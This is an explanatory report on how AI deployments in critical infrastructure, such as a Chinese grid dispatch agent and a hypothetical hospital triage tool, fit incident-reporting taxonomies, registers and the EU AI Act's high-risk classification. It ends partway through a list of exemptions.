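# Criteria for classifying AI deployments in critical infrastructure as safety-relevant events

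## What is being classified and why it matters

Electricity companies, hospitals, banks and armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of their work. Some of these deployments (putting an AI system into live use in an organisation's operations) bear on public safety and many do not, so regulators, operators and researchers need criteria for telling them apart. The term "safety-relevant event" covers anything that a scheme, for reasons of safety, requires someone to register, approve, report or count. No single law defines the term. Existing schemes developed separately and for different purposes, and the same deployment can matter a great deal under one and not at all under another.

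A case from eastern China shows the difficulty of classifying such deployments. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026, power began to flow backwards through the local grid in Xinchang County as temperatures rose and solar output surged. The State Grid Zhejiang Electric Power Supply Company's AI dispatch agent issued commands that halted hydropower units and changed the operating mode of two 35-kilovolt and three 10-kilovolt lines, which ended the reverse flow. The report comes from state media, cites no independent measurement of the results, and does not mention a dispatcher approving the commands.

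Elsewhere in the same province, a person is still involved in handling faults. After a typhoon made landfall in July 2025, a dispatcher in Jiaxing dealt with a tripped line with the help of "Qihang", a decision-support system that China Daily (2025) described as a virtual chief dispatcher. Zhang Shuwei, chief economist at the Draworld Centre think-tank, told Dialogue Earth that AI could have only a limited impact on China's grids even in a supporting role, so the Xinchang agent may well be unusual.

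According to Xinhua, nothing went wrong in Xinchang. The day such an agent goes live could still count as an event, since an engineer can date it like the commissioning of any other equipment. Whether anyone outside the company needs to record it depends on what the record would be used for.

### What a classification can trigger

A classification can have four consequences: an entry in a register, a requirement for prior approval, a report to an authority, or a count in a dataset. The harm from a misclassification depends on which of these follows.

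New York is building something close to a register of utilities' AI use. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). In Connecticut the attorney general, William Tong, and the state's consumer counsel asked the utility regulator for a similar review, which would cover each AI system and the level of human oversight over it. In WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), Tong complained that utilities certainly use AI but that the public cannot find out how much or where. A missing entry in a register does more harm than an unnecessary one, which only adds some paperwork for the utility. New York's commission intends to use the reports to decide which rules it needs,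 and it is unlikely to write a rule for a system it doesn't know about. Registers can therefore err on the side of including too much. But utilities cannot report what they don't know, and one expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

Prior approval leaves less room for error in either direction. Because no harm has yet occurred, its criteria have to rest on facts available before the system runs, such as what it can control and who can overrule it. A missed review lets an unexamined controller act on live equipment, while a needless review delays deployment, and some of these tools make the grid safer. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a model of one very cold week in Europe in which AI that trimmed heating and cooling in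 large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. A regulator who held up that system for a year would have left the grid with smaller reserves in such a week.

Reports to an authority usually have a deadline. Under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, companies will have 72 hours to report a cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransomware payment, once the final rules are in place. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) expects the rules to cover more than 300,000 entities, and a company that wrongly assumes it is exempt may face penalties, according to an analysis on the legal-news site Mondaq. The Act concerns cyber incidents, so it doesn't cover an AI agent that works as intended, but reporting criteria for AI deployments face the same design problem. A supervisor on shift has to recognise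 the trigger within hours. If the trigger is vague and there are penalties for not reporting, every company in doubt has a reason to report, until the authority can no longer pick out the cases that need a response.

A consistent bias harms a dataset much more than a single wrong count. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) explains that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds its cases in reputable news outlets. If someone counted deployments the same way, they would include the Xinchang agent because a news agency wrote about it, but miss an identical agent at a utility with no press office. A rising total might then reflect only a rising number of press releases.

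### Which infrastructure counts as critical

In the United States, infrastructure is critical if its loss would have "a debilitating effect on security", the national economy, or public health or safety, according to an archived federal page, *Sector-Specific Agencies*. The State of Maine reproduces the federal list of 16 sectors: energy; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; dams; water and wastewater; chemicals; critical manufacturing; the defence industrial base; information technology; communications; transport; financial services; healthcare and public health; emergency services; food and agriculture; government facilities; and commercial facilities.

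The European Union has more than one list of critical sectors. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, on keeping essential services running through disruption, lists eleven sectors, and the NIS2 Directive of the same year, on cybersecurity, lists eighteen. The critical infrastructure entry in the AI Act of 2024's list of high-risk uses is much shorter. It covers only AI systems meant as safety components (roughly, parts whose failure would endanger health, safety or property) in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

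| Sector | US list of 16 | EU resilience and cybersecurity directives | EU AI Act, critical-infrastructure entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes | Yes, in both | Electricity, gas and heating supply |
| Defence | The arms industry only | No defence sector in either | No; the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Healthcare | Yes | Yes, in both | No; other provisions reach medical devices and emergency triage |
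| Finance | Yes | Yes, as banking and financial market infrastructure | No; another entry covers credit scoring |

Energy is the only one of the four sectors that appears in every column. The defence row is the most likely to mislead. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, an archived federal description, defines the defence industrial base as the industrial complex that designs, produces and maintains military weapons systems. An army that uses AI to choose targets is not part of that sector, and no European list in the table covers it either, so criteria for military deployments must come from another source.

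Sector lists also leave the status of some infrastructure unclear and do not distinguish between more and less critical systems within a sector. According to Mondaq's analysis, data centres have no clear place in the American scheme, although a presidential order of July 2025 treats AI data centres as essential to national security. A utility's billing chatbot belongs to the energy sector just as much as its dispatch agent does. CISA seems to want finer distinctions. Its October 2026 strategy, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), promises "consequence-based analysis" and puts first the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage.

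### What "advanced AI" means, and when it is in use

Writers on infrastructure use "advanced AI" loosely. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes three kinds of AI. Traditional machine learning forecasts and finds patterns in data, generative AI produces text or code, and agents are generative models that can also take actions. Operators have used traditional machine learning for decades, but Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. Official vocabulary has since become vaguer. CISA's 2026 strategy, for example, discusses AI under the heading of "super intelligence".

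The grid cases are better sorted by what the system may do without a person than by the technique it uses. A system may be allowed only to inform, to recommend, to act after approval, or to act alone. According to Xinhua, the Xinchang agent, which switches power lines, acts alone. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, a method much older than today's chatbots. If "advanced" meant "generative", a chatbot that explains a bill would qualify, while the Xinchang agent might not.

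The word "adoption" is also ambiguous about timing. An announcement commits an organisation to very little. In July 2026, China Southern Power Grid (2026) publicised an agent that drafted a plan for a distribution network in ten minutes at a trade event, which is evidence of a demonstration but not of use on the grid. A contract or partnership commits people and money. For instance, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has agreed with Amazon Web Services to develop AI tools for grid operators and test them in the laboratory's own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

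"Pilot" is the most ambiguous label. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* reports that the German utility Stadtwerk am See worked on prototype AI controllers with data from an industrial estate and simulated the control of the grid. Sandia Lab News reports that researchers at Sandia, a US national laboratory, tried AI controls on a microgrid, a small local network, at Texas Tech University. Xinhua also calls the Xinchang system a pilot, but it halted real hydropower units on a public grid, which for safety purposes is live use over a small territory. Whatever the operator calls a system, it is in live use if a wrong output could reach working equipment, or a person who relies on that output to run the equipment.

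An AI system can be in live use without controlling infrastructure. California's grid operator has put generative and agentic AI into its outage management system, where operators spend long hours reviewing outage information, according to *Here, at last*, a DISTRIBUTECH conference programme entry. Nothing in the entry suggests that the software controls the flow of electricity.

Anyone who classifies AI uses from public sources has to establish first what stage each use has reached, and often cannot. Crichton and colleagues reviewed government and academic accounts of AI in finance, water and energy. For some uses, they could not tell whether operators had already adopted them, were considering them or merely thought them feasible.

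### Incidents, hazards and the Xinchang agent

The OECD supplies the vocabulary for harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, divide cases by whether harm has happened or could happen. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

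- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of law that protects fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition with one change: the system "could plausibly lead" to such a harm.

A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to any of these, or to a disaster that may exceed a community's capacity to cope. Engineers eventually restore supply after almost every blackout, so on a literal reading of "irreversible", even a long one would qualify only through the deaths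 or damage it caused. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction judge seriousness, and they allow small incidents to add up to a serious one.

A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if chance or a late intervention had not prevented it. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. If the Xinchang agent had sent a command that would have cut off a village, and a dispatcher had cancelled it in time, that would have been a near miss.

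An incident requires actual harm. As far as Xinhua's account goes, nobody lost supply, and the switching was ordinary grid management, not a disruption. The only possible harm is financial, which Perset and Aranda include under harm to property. The owner of the hydropower units that stopped may have lost money. But dispatchers routinely curtail generators when there is too much power on the lines, and if a human would have given the same order, it is hard to say that the AI caused the loss. The deployment is therefore at most a hazard, not an incident or a serious incident.

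An AI deployment counts as a hazard only if it could "plausibly" lead to harm, and Perset and Aranda set no threshold for that word. If any conceivable path to harm were enough, every AI system in a control room would be a hazard, and the category wouldn't distinguish between deployments. A more useful reading requires a mechanism that someone can explain, and RAND describes two. An AI system may make erratic decisions in an emergency that its training data barely covered. Harm may also arise when only some operators have AI. In thousands of simulations of a power grid, performance began to decline as more of the operators had AI, because those without it struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves.

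Neither finding is about Xinchang, but they make a path to harm credible for an agent that commands switches directly. The path is much less credible for a tool that drafts planning reports for engineers to check. Hard limits on the agent's commands, or a dispatcher with the time and authority to veto them, could still block the agent's path to harm, but Xinhua describes no such safeguards. The agent is therefore a reasonable candidate for the hazard category, and an engineer with access to the control room could determine in a day whether it belongs there.

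### The order of the decisions

Using the OECD's definitions alone, few operators will be able to classify a deployment more precisely than "perhaps a hazard". They can answer the remaining questions faster by ruling out easy cases early. The first question is which kinds of case a scheme accepts, because an incident database may exclude a deployment that hurt nobody. The second is what the system does. If its failure would endanger neither people nor supply, as with most billing chatbots, the inquiry can usually stop. If the system does perform a safety function, the operator has to judge whether the change is significant, meaning large enough to need a new safety review. Nuclear, rail and aviation regulators have long experience with that judgement. The operator then applies the thresholds for its own sector, since a limit in megawatts doesn't apply to a hospital or a bank.

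A deployment's classification can still change if only the vendor has checked that the system does what its safe use requires, or if no law, contract or insurance policy settles who pays when it fails. Once the operator knows these facts, it can decide whether to report, to whom and how soon. If harm has already occurred, the operator may need to report before finishing the analysis to meet a 72-hour deadline.

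## Incident taxonomies and where a deployment without harm fits

Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI triage tool in their emergency departments. It uses each new patient's symptoms and vital signs to suggest how urgently the patient needs a doctor, and a nurse can overrule it. The tool has been in use for six months with no known harm to patients. A health ministry might well still want it on record.

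Schemes for collecting AI incidents usually have an entry rule, which determines which cases are included, and a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories that annotators use to describe ("code") those cases. The entry rule matters more for the triage tool, because annotators code only the cases that are included. Editors of the main databases would reject the tool, but a reporter could file it as a hazard on the OECD's form. One schema designed specifically for critical digital infrastructure has no values for a system that hasn't failed.

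### Databases of harmful events

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that editors compile from news articles, court filings and other documents. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system played an important part. They give editors five questions:

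- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the AI help to cause the harm?
- Is there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Is the evidence adequate?

The triage tool fails the fourth question because nobody has come to harm. Its first day in a hospital is a specific event with a date, and a press release would be enough evidence that it is in use. Without a harm, editors also cannot apply the third question, because they test causation by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

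Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, and a built-in safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't qualify. Suppose the tool ranks a man with a heart attack as non-urgent. If his daughter, a cardiologist, intervenes and gets him seen, that is a near harm. If the triage nurse corrects the ranking, it may not be, because the guide treats human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, and checking rankings is the nurse's job. On that reading, the hospitals with the most careful nurses would generate the fewest records, however often the tool was wrong.

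The database also keeps reports on "issues", which are alleged harms that have not yet occurred or been detected. A published audit which found that the tool underrates abdominal pain in older patients would qualify. Without an audit, a complaint or some other allegation, there is nothing to file. That is reasonable for a collection of past harms, but it makes absence from the database weak evidence of safety, especially for a tool whose mistakes look like ordinary delays. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A patient who deteriorates after an hour too long in the waiting room will appear in the hospital's records, but nobody may connect the delay with the tool.

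The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository covers potential as well as actual harm. Its definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, requires "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A quiet rollout in ten hospitals doesn't meet that definition. In practice, the repository seems more inclusive. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to its entries on smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft one, because no AI application caused either. A public controversy about the triage tool might therefore get it into the repository even if no patient was harmed.

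By September 2024, the AIAAIC Repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, according to Agarwal and Nene, while the AI Incident Database held 759 incidents. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) noted that the two collections differed considerably in size and thought the likely reason was that they used different definitions and collection methods. They also found that more than 99 percent of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English. If the ten hospitals were in Poland, an injury caused by the tool could be missing from that database.

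### The OECD's hazard option

The OECD's common reporting framework is the most accommodating of the schemes. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's system for classifying AI, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 more to fill gaps. Of the resulting 29, seven are mandatory:

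- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The permitted values for severity include "hazard", so a reporter can file the triage tool as a hazard with "physical" as the type of harm. The field for the AI's relation to the incident is harder to fill in. Its options include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error, which all apply only when something has already gone wrong, so the reporter would have to choose "other" and explain.

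The framework makes the most useful facts about a deployment optional. One field records whether the case involves critical infrastructure, with healthcare among the choices. Another records the breadth of deployment. Ten hospitals under one owner would probably count as "narrow", since the framework's examples of that category are a company or a city. A third records the system's highest level of autonomy, which would be low if a nurse confirms every ranking and medium if a ranking takes effect unless a nurse steps in. The name of the system and the organisations behind it are also optional, so a health ministry might be unable to find the tool from a complete hazard report. Perset and colleagues allow reporting bodies to make further fields mandatory, and a ministry that wanted to hear about deployments could start with these.

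Like the OECD's definition, the form sets no threshold for a hazard. The monitor's practice is a poor guide, judging by the OECD's April 2026 entry *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps*. The entry summarises research by Rubrik, a data-security company, which warned that businesses were adopting autonomous AI agents faster than they could govern them. An AI model wrote the summary and chose the label, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official views. According to the model's explanation, the article reports no actual harm and consists of forecasts and concerns, but it counts as a hazard because agents could plausibly contribute to cyberattacks. The entry lists healthcare among the industries, but its summary and explanation identify no particular agent, hospital or event.

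One entry can't show how the monitor handles hazards in general, but if this counts as a hazard, so does the triage tool. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, by contrast, editors should presume that forecasts without an event are not incidents, so such forecasts are at most issues. Because the monitor draws on news, a company that sells security products can also get a general warning listed by publicising it. To be useful to a regulator, a hazard entry would need at least a named system, a place where it is in use, and a credible path to harm.

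### CSET's harm issues and MIT's severity scores

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has a stricter category for harm that hasn't happened. In Hoffmann and Frase's framework, an AI harm has four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the event or issue. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, while a harm issue is harm that did not occur but had a reasonable probability of occurring. A near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent.

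Their example is a self-driving car that fails to see a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, the episode is still a harm issue, because the car has a known fault that could injure somebody next time.

The triage tool would become a harm issue once someone found a comparable fault, such as a tendency to misread low blood pressure in young athletes. Until then, it falls outside the framework. This rule is better than "could plausibly lead to harm" because it depends on evidence about the particular system. However, Hoffmann and Frase don't put a number on "reasonable probability", and they expect each organisation to write its own detailed definitions.

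The requirement of a direct link excludes harms that merely coincide with the use of an AI system. Hoffmann and Frase don't count a driverless metro train's crash into a wall in Delhi in 2017 as an AI harm, because staff had failed to apply the train's brakes after a maintenance check. Likewise, a death in one of the ten emergency departments is not an AI harm just because the triage tool was running at the time.

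CSET has adapted the framework for the AI Incident Database. Two annotators classify each incident independently, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. They separate events from issues only for tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss. Hoffmann and Frase found that reports rarely had enough detail to make this distinction for intangible harm, such as discrimination. If the tool ranked patients of one ethnic group lower and nobody could identify an injury, the annotators would record differential treatment without saying whether harm had occurred.

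CSET's proposal for mandatory reporting would not cover the triage tool either. In *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), Dixon and Frase call for reports of every incident, however minor, and of near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues' summary, a report would give the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. The technical data would include documents such as model cards, which describe how a model works and where it performs badly. A hospital could ask its vendor for a model card before first using the tool, but the proposal would require the hospital to send one to the authorities only after an incident or near miss.

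Two other sets of categories deal with causes. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what an AI system was for, what technology it used and why it failed, and annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". "Potential" means that the annotator is unsure whether the label is correct, not that harm may happen in future. If an annotator gives "distributional bias" as a potential cause, the system has already failed and bias may be the reason. The triage tool has not failed, so its entry would cover only goals and methods.

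The causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository was designed to classify risks, so it can describe the triage tool. The repository's incident tracker now uses the taxonomy for incidents too. The taxonomy records whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The risk that a bad ranking leaves a patient waiting would be classified as caused by an AI, unintentional and arising after deployment. The repository also sorts risks by subject into seven domains and, by Sidhu and colleagues' count, 24 subdomains. None of these categories distinguishes the triage tool from most other software that makes mistakes.

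The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies both taxonomies to real incidents and scores their severity for ten types of harm, from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"). The scale has no score for a system that has harmed nobody, so a coder who gave the triage tool a 1 would group it with tools that had caused small injuries.

The scores are approximate. A language model assigns them, and in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) reported from preliminary spot checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 percent of incidents. Two points on the five-point scale is the difference between a negligible harm and a mid-range one. Mylius called the patterns in the data illustrative. The tool's cases came from the AI Incident Database, so the ten hospitals would not have been among them.

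### Agarwal and Nene's schema, field by field

Agarwal, of India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, and Nene, of India's Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, wrote their 30-field schema because they thought existing databases recorded too little about each case. By their comparison, both the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository lacked six of these fields: the application's version, the incident's severity and causes, and harm to property, mental health and human rights. The table shows what a hospital could enter for the triage tool.

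| Fields in the schema | Entry for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Incident ID, title and summary | Possible, though the summary would describe a deployment |
| Incident date | The day the tool went live, which may differ between hospitals |
| Incident location(s) | Ten addresses |
| Affected party(ies) | Nobody known |
| Sector(s) impacted | Healthcare, if "impacted" can mean "using the tool" |
| Incident issue(s) | Blank, unless someone has raised a concern |
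| Application name, version, technology(ies) and purpose | Available from the vendor |
| Application deployer and developer | The hospitals and the vendor |
| Application transparency | How far staff and patients can understand and challenge a ranking |
| Incident severity | No suitable value |
| Incident cause(s) | Blank, as nothing has failed |
| Physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal or regulatory, and human rights harm | Eight blanks |
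| Link to a description or news article | A press release, if there is one |
| Submitter's name and email, news source(s) and extra information | Available, but kept from the public |

The facts about the application fit well, but those about the incident hardly fit at all. The accompanying taxonomy, which sorts cases by incident type, affected system, severity, cause and harm, has the same gap. Its six incident types are network disruption, degraded service, security breach, AI mismanagement, operational failure and a failure of predictive maintenance. "AI mismanagement" covers faulty AI decisions, so it would include a wrong ranking, but no type covers a tool that works. Severity runs from critical to low, and even "low" means a minor interruption or a brief slowdown.

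Agarwal and Nene mainly had telecommunications and energy in mind, so the AI dispatch agent in Xinchang is a fairer test of their taxonomy than a hospital. An annotator could enter the agent's affected system as "core network", a category whose examples include an energy grid control centre. The annotator would still leave the incident type and severity blank because, by Xinhua's account, the agent did what its operators wanted.

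The schema also lacks a field for what the system is allowed to do without human involvement, which matters a great deal for both the hospital tool and the grid agent. With that field and a severity value for "no known harm", the schema would make a decent register of deployments. Agarwal and Nene's complaint about the AI Incident Database is partly out of date. They found no field for the application's name, but the 2026 guide has one for "implicated systems".

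### Counting one model in ten hospitals

Suppose the vendor updates the tool in March, the new version ranks patients with sepsis too low, and four patients in each hospital suffer harm before anyone notices. This could count as one incident (the update), ten (the hospitals) or forty (the patients). Sidhu and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many people or deployments.

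The AI Incident Database has working rules for dividing events into records, but they allow more than one answer. Editors attach reports of the same event to one record. A separate event involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm is a "variant". Atherton and McGregor also let editors keep a record of a broad episode alongside records of particular events within it, as long as each smaller event has its own documentation and is useful to look up separately. One editor could reasonably open a record for the March update and another for a hospital where the coroner held an inquest, while a second editor might open ten. Under the OECD's definition, which includes a "series of events", a single report could cover everything.

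The right count depends on who needs it. An engineer looking for the fault needs to know that there is only one. A hospital manager assessing the tool's danger needs to know about all forty patients and how many patients the tool has ranked in total, but none of these schemes has a field for that total. Recording the software version with every case would at least let researchers group the cases later. Agarwal and Nene's schema has a version field, and the OECD's form has an optional one.

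The incident's dates are also hard to determine. It could begin with the update, the first wrong ranking or the first injury, and it could end when the vendor repairs the software or when the last patient recovers. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template includes start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them. In their own template, an incident ends when the system returns to normal functioning, and reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Before March, the ten hospitals have only a go-live date to enter, because they use the tool continuously, with no natural end point.

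Deciding whether harm has occurred can be just as hard. A woman with sepsis who waits 50 minutes in pain has suffered, but a hospital might call the event a near miss because she recovered fully. Under a scheme that includes only actual harm, whether her case was included would depend on the hospital's choice of words. Sidhu and colleagues leave open both where to draw the line between harm and a near miss and whether events with unrealised harm should count as incidents.

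### Where the schemes need to agree

Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist because they serve different purposes, with some describing why a system failed and others what harm it did. But they think conflicting definitions must eventually be reconciled, because a definition in law determines who has to report what.

The first half of the argument holds for most categories. An annotator could code the sepsis failure as a data problem in one taxonomy and as physical harm in another without contradiction. Using several taxonomies is also becoming easier. Mylius's tool can reclassify old cases under a new taxonomy, though he found that it makes errors. The AI Incident Database already hosts several taxonomies, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, none of them covers the whole database.

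Severity is an exception, because the competing scales measure the same thing. For example, the triage tool could stop working in all ten hospitals for a day while nurses ranked patients by hand and no one came to harm. Agarwal and Nene's taxonomy gives "complete system failures" as an example of critical severity, but on MIT's scale the physical harm would be negligible at most. Atherton and McGregor's guide would exclude the outage from the AI Incident Database because it had no serious consequences. If a regulator tied a reporting deadline to severity, the choice of scale would determine whether the hospitals had to report within a day, within a month or not at all. A severity scale used that way is part of the legal definition and needs to be reconciled along with it.

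Sidhu and colleagues' reason for reconciling definitions doesn't apply to voluntary databases, whose entry rules impose no duties. Those rules still limit what anyone can learn, because reclassifying entries can't recover a deployment that editors rejected. Merging the rules isn't necessary to deal with this. Hoffmann and Frase ask organisations that adapt their framework to document which parts they kept and which they changed, so that others can tell where two datasets are comparable. Similar documentation for the databases would show researchers that a hazard in the OECD's monitor may be classed as an issue in the AI Incident Database and be missing from the AIAAIC Repository.

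Lawmakers could reconcile the legal definitions of an incident without extending them to deployments that have harmed nobody. The ten hospitals would fit better in a separate register that recorded the system's name, version and operator in the same fields as the incident databases. If the first hospital then reported a cluster of badly ranked sepsis patients, the regulator could find the other nine and warn them the same day.

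## Deciding whether a system performs a safety function

A register of AI deployments needs a rule for leaving out systems that don't affect safety, such as billing chatbots. The obvious rule is to include only systems that protect people or could hurt people if they failed. The EU's AI Act contains a detailed legal version of that rule, though with heavier consequences than an entry in a register. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system (usually the company that develops and sells it) must meet requirements such as human oversight before the system goes on the market, and must report serious incidents afterwards under Article 73.

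The main guide to applying the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's summary page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft, so their examples may change. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act.

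### Purpose and failure

Under Article 3(14) of the EU AI Act, an AI system is a "safety component" if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. According to the European Commission, meeting either condition is enough.

A system qualifies by the purpose route if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The evidence for that intention is in the system's instructions, technical documents and advertising. A camera system that stops a factory robot when someone steps into the robot's cell qualifies this way. The failure route depends on how the product works and how it can go wrong. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that controls the closing of lift doors. Its provider may only want the lift to run efficiently, but a malfunction could injure a passenger.

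The Commission interprets "failure" broadly, to include wrong outputs, late outputs and a gradual decline in performance, but it is stricter about danger. The malfunction has to increase a hazard, for instance by blocking a protective response or leaving a machine in an unsafe state. A theoretical possibility of harm isn't enough, and neither is financial loss, reputational damage or inconvenience. This test is easier to apply than the OECD's "could plausibly lead" to harm, because an engineer can check whether a particular malfunction leads to a particular danger.

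A safety component is high-risk only if it meets further conditions in Article 6, which differ between products and infrastructure. For products, Article 6(1) requires the AI system to be a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. These laws cover lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices, among other products. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. Some of these laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow official standards. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, some companies had hoped that this option would keep their products out of the high-risk category, but the Commission rejected that reading.

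Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, an exhaustive list of uses in eight areas. Point 2 covers critical infrastructure, specifically safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the main utilities. A system can fall under this point without being part of a product that an outside body assesses.

### The conditions for infrastructure

To be high-risk under point 2, an AI system must be a safety component and serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure. The European Commission adds that a member state must have identified the operator as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same pressure-monitoring AI could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at a neighbouring one.

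This is difficult for providers, who have to classify a system before they sell it and may not know which customers have critical status. The Commission suggests that providers can meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or that a critical operator can demand compliance in its contract without revealing why. Either would work for a careful buyer, but an operator that forgets to ask for compliance could end up with a system its provider never considered high-risk.

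The Commission also gives "safety component" a narrower meaning in infrastructure than in products. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could cause physical harm to people or property. It can do so by detecting danger or the need for maintenance, preventing or limiting harm, mitigating its consequences, or supervising another safety system. The definition excludes systems that merely support, inform, organise or optimise, and those that serve only cybersecurity. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

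| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Finding anomalies in grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown; guarding a site's perimeter with cameras or radar | Warning the control centre of a likely outage; forecasting demand |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic; spotting heavy objects on weak bridges; translating between drivers and the control centre | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |
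| Water | Sensing pressure in the supply network; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| Heating | No example | Patrolling a plant with robots that can only detect problems |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre | Predicting network load; managing trouble tickets |

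The electricity examples are hard to reconcile. A system that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability. Another of the Commission's examples does much the same but is not high-risk, because it only enriches the decisions of the operator who checks the anomalies. The Commission says the outage-warning tool is not high-risk either, because it is one precaution among several, it doesn't act by itself, and a false warning causes no outage. But a missed warning could matter a great deal if dispatchers had come to depend on the tool. The translation tool is the oddest entry in the table, since it protects the roads much less directly than an outage warning protects the grid.

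The Commission says that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III. But in several of the excluded examples, a person stands between the system's output and the equipment, which seems to be a large part of why the Commission finds no "direct" safety function. A system's authority to act is therefore likely to influence its classification in practice. Backup systems also affect classification. The Commission lists detecting worn parts as a safety function, but predictive maintenance on gas pipelines is not high-risk where other safety systems keep working independently.

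An AI dispatch agent like the one in Xinchang would be a borderline case if a European operator used it. The agent switches equipment by itself, so it does more than inform. Its provider could describe its purpose as protecting lines from overload, which sounds like a safety function, or as using more solar power, which sounds like optimisation. Under the failure route, the description wouldn't matter, because a wrong command to a live line can endanger people and property. But the Commission would classify an AI system in infrastructure as a safety component "only if it performs one of the following safety functions", so the failure route would no longer apply to infrastructure.

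This choice excludes more than any other in the draft. It also fits poorly with the Commission's own explanation that point 2 exists because a failure could endanger people's lives and health on a large scale. A court could decide that Article 3(14) means the same thing for a power grid as for a lift.

### When an exemption applies

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it does at least one of the following:

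- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
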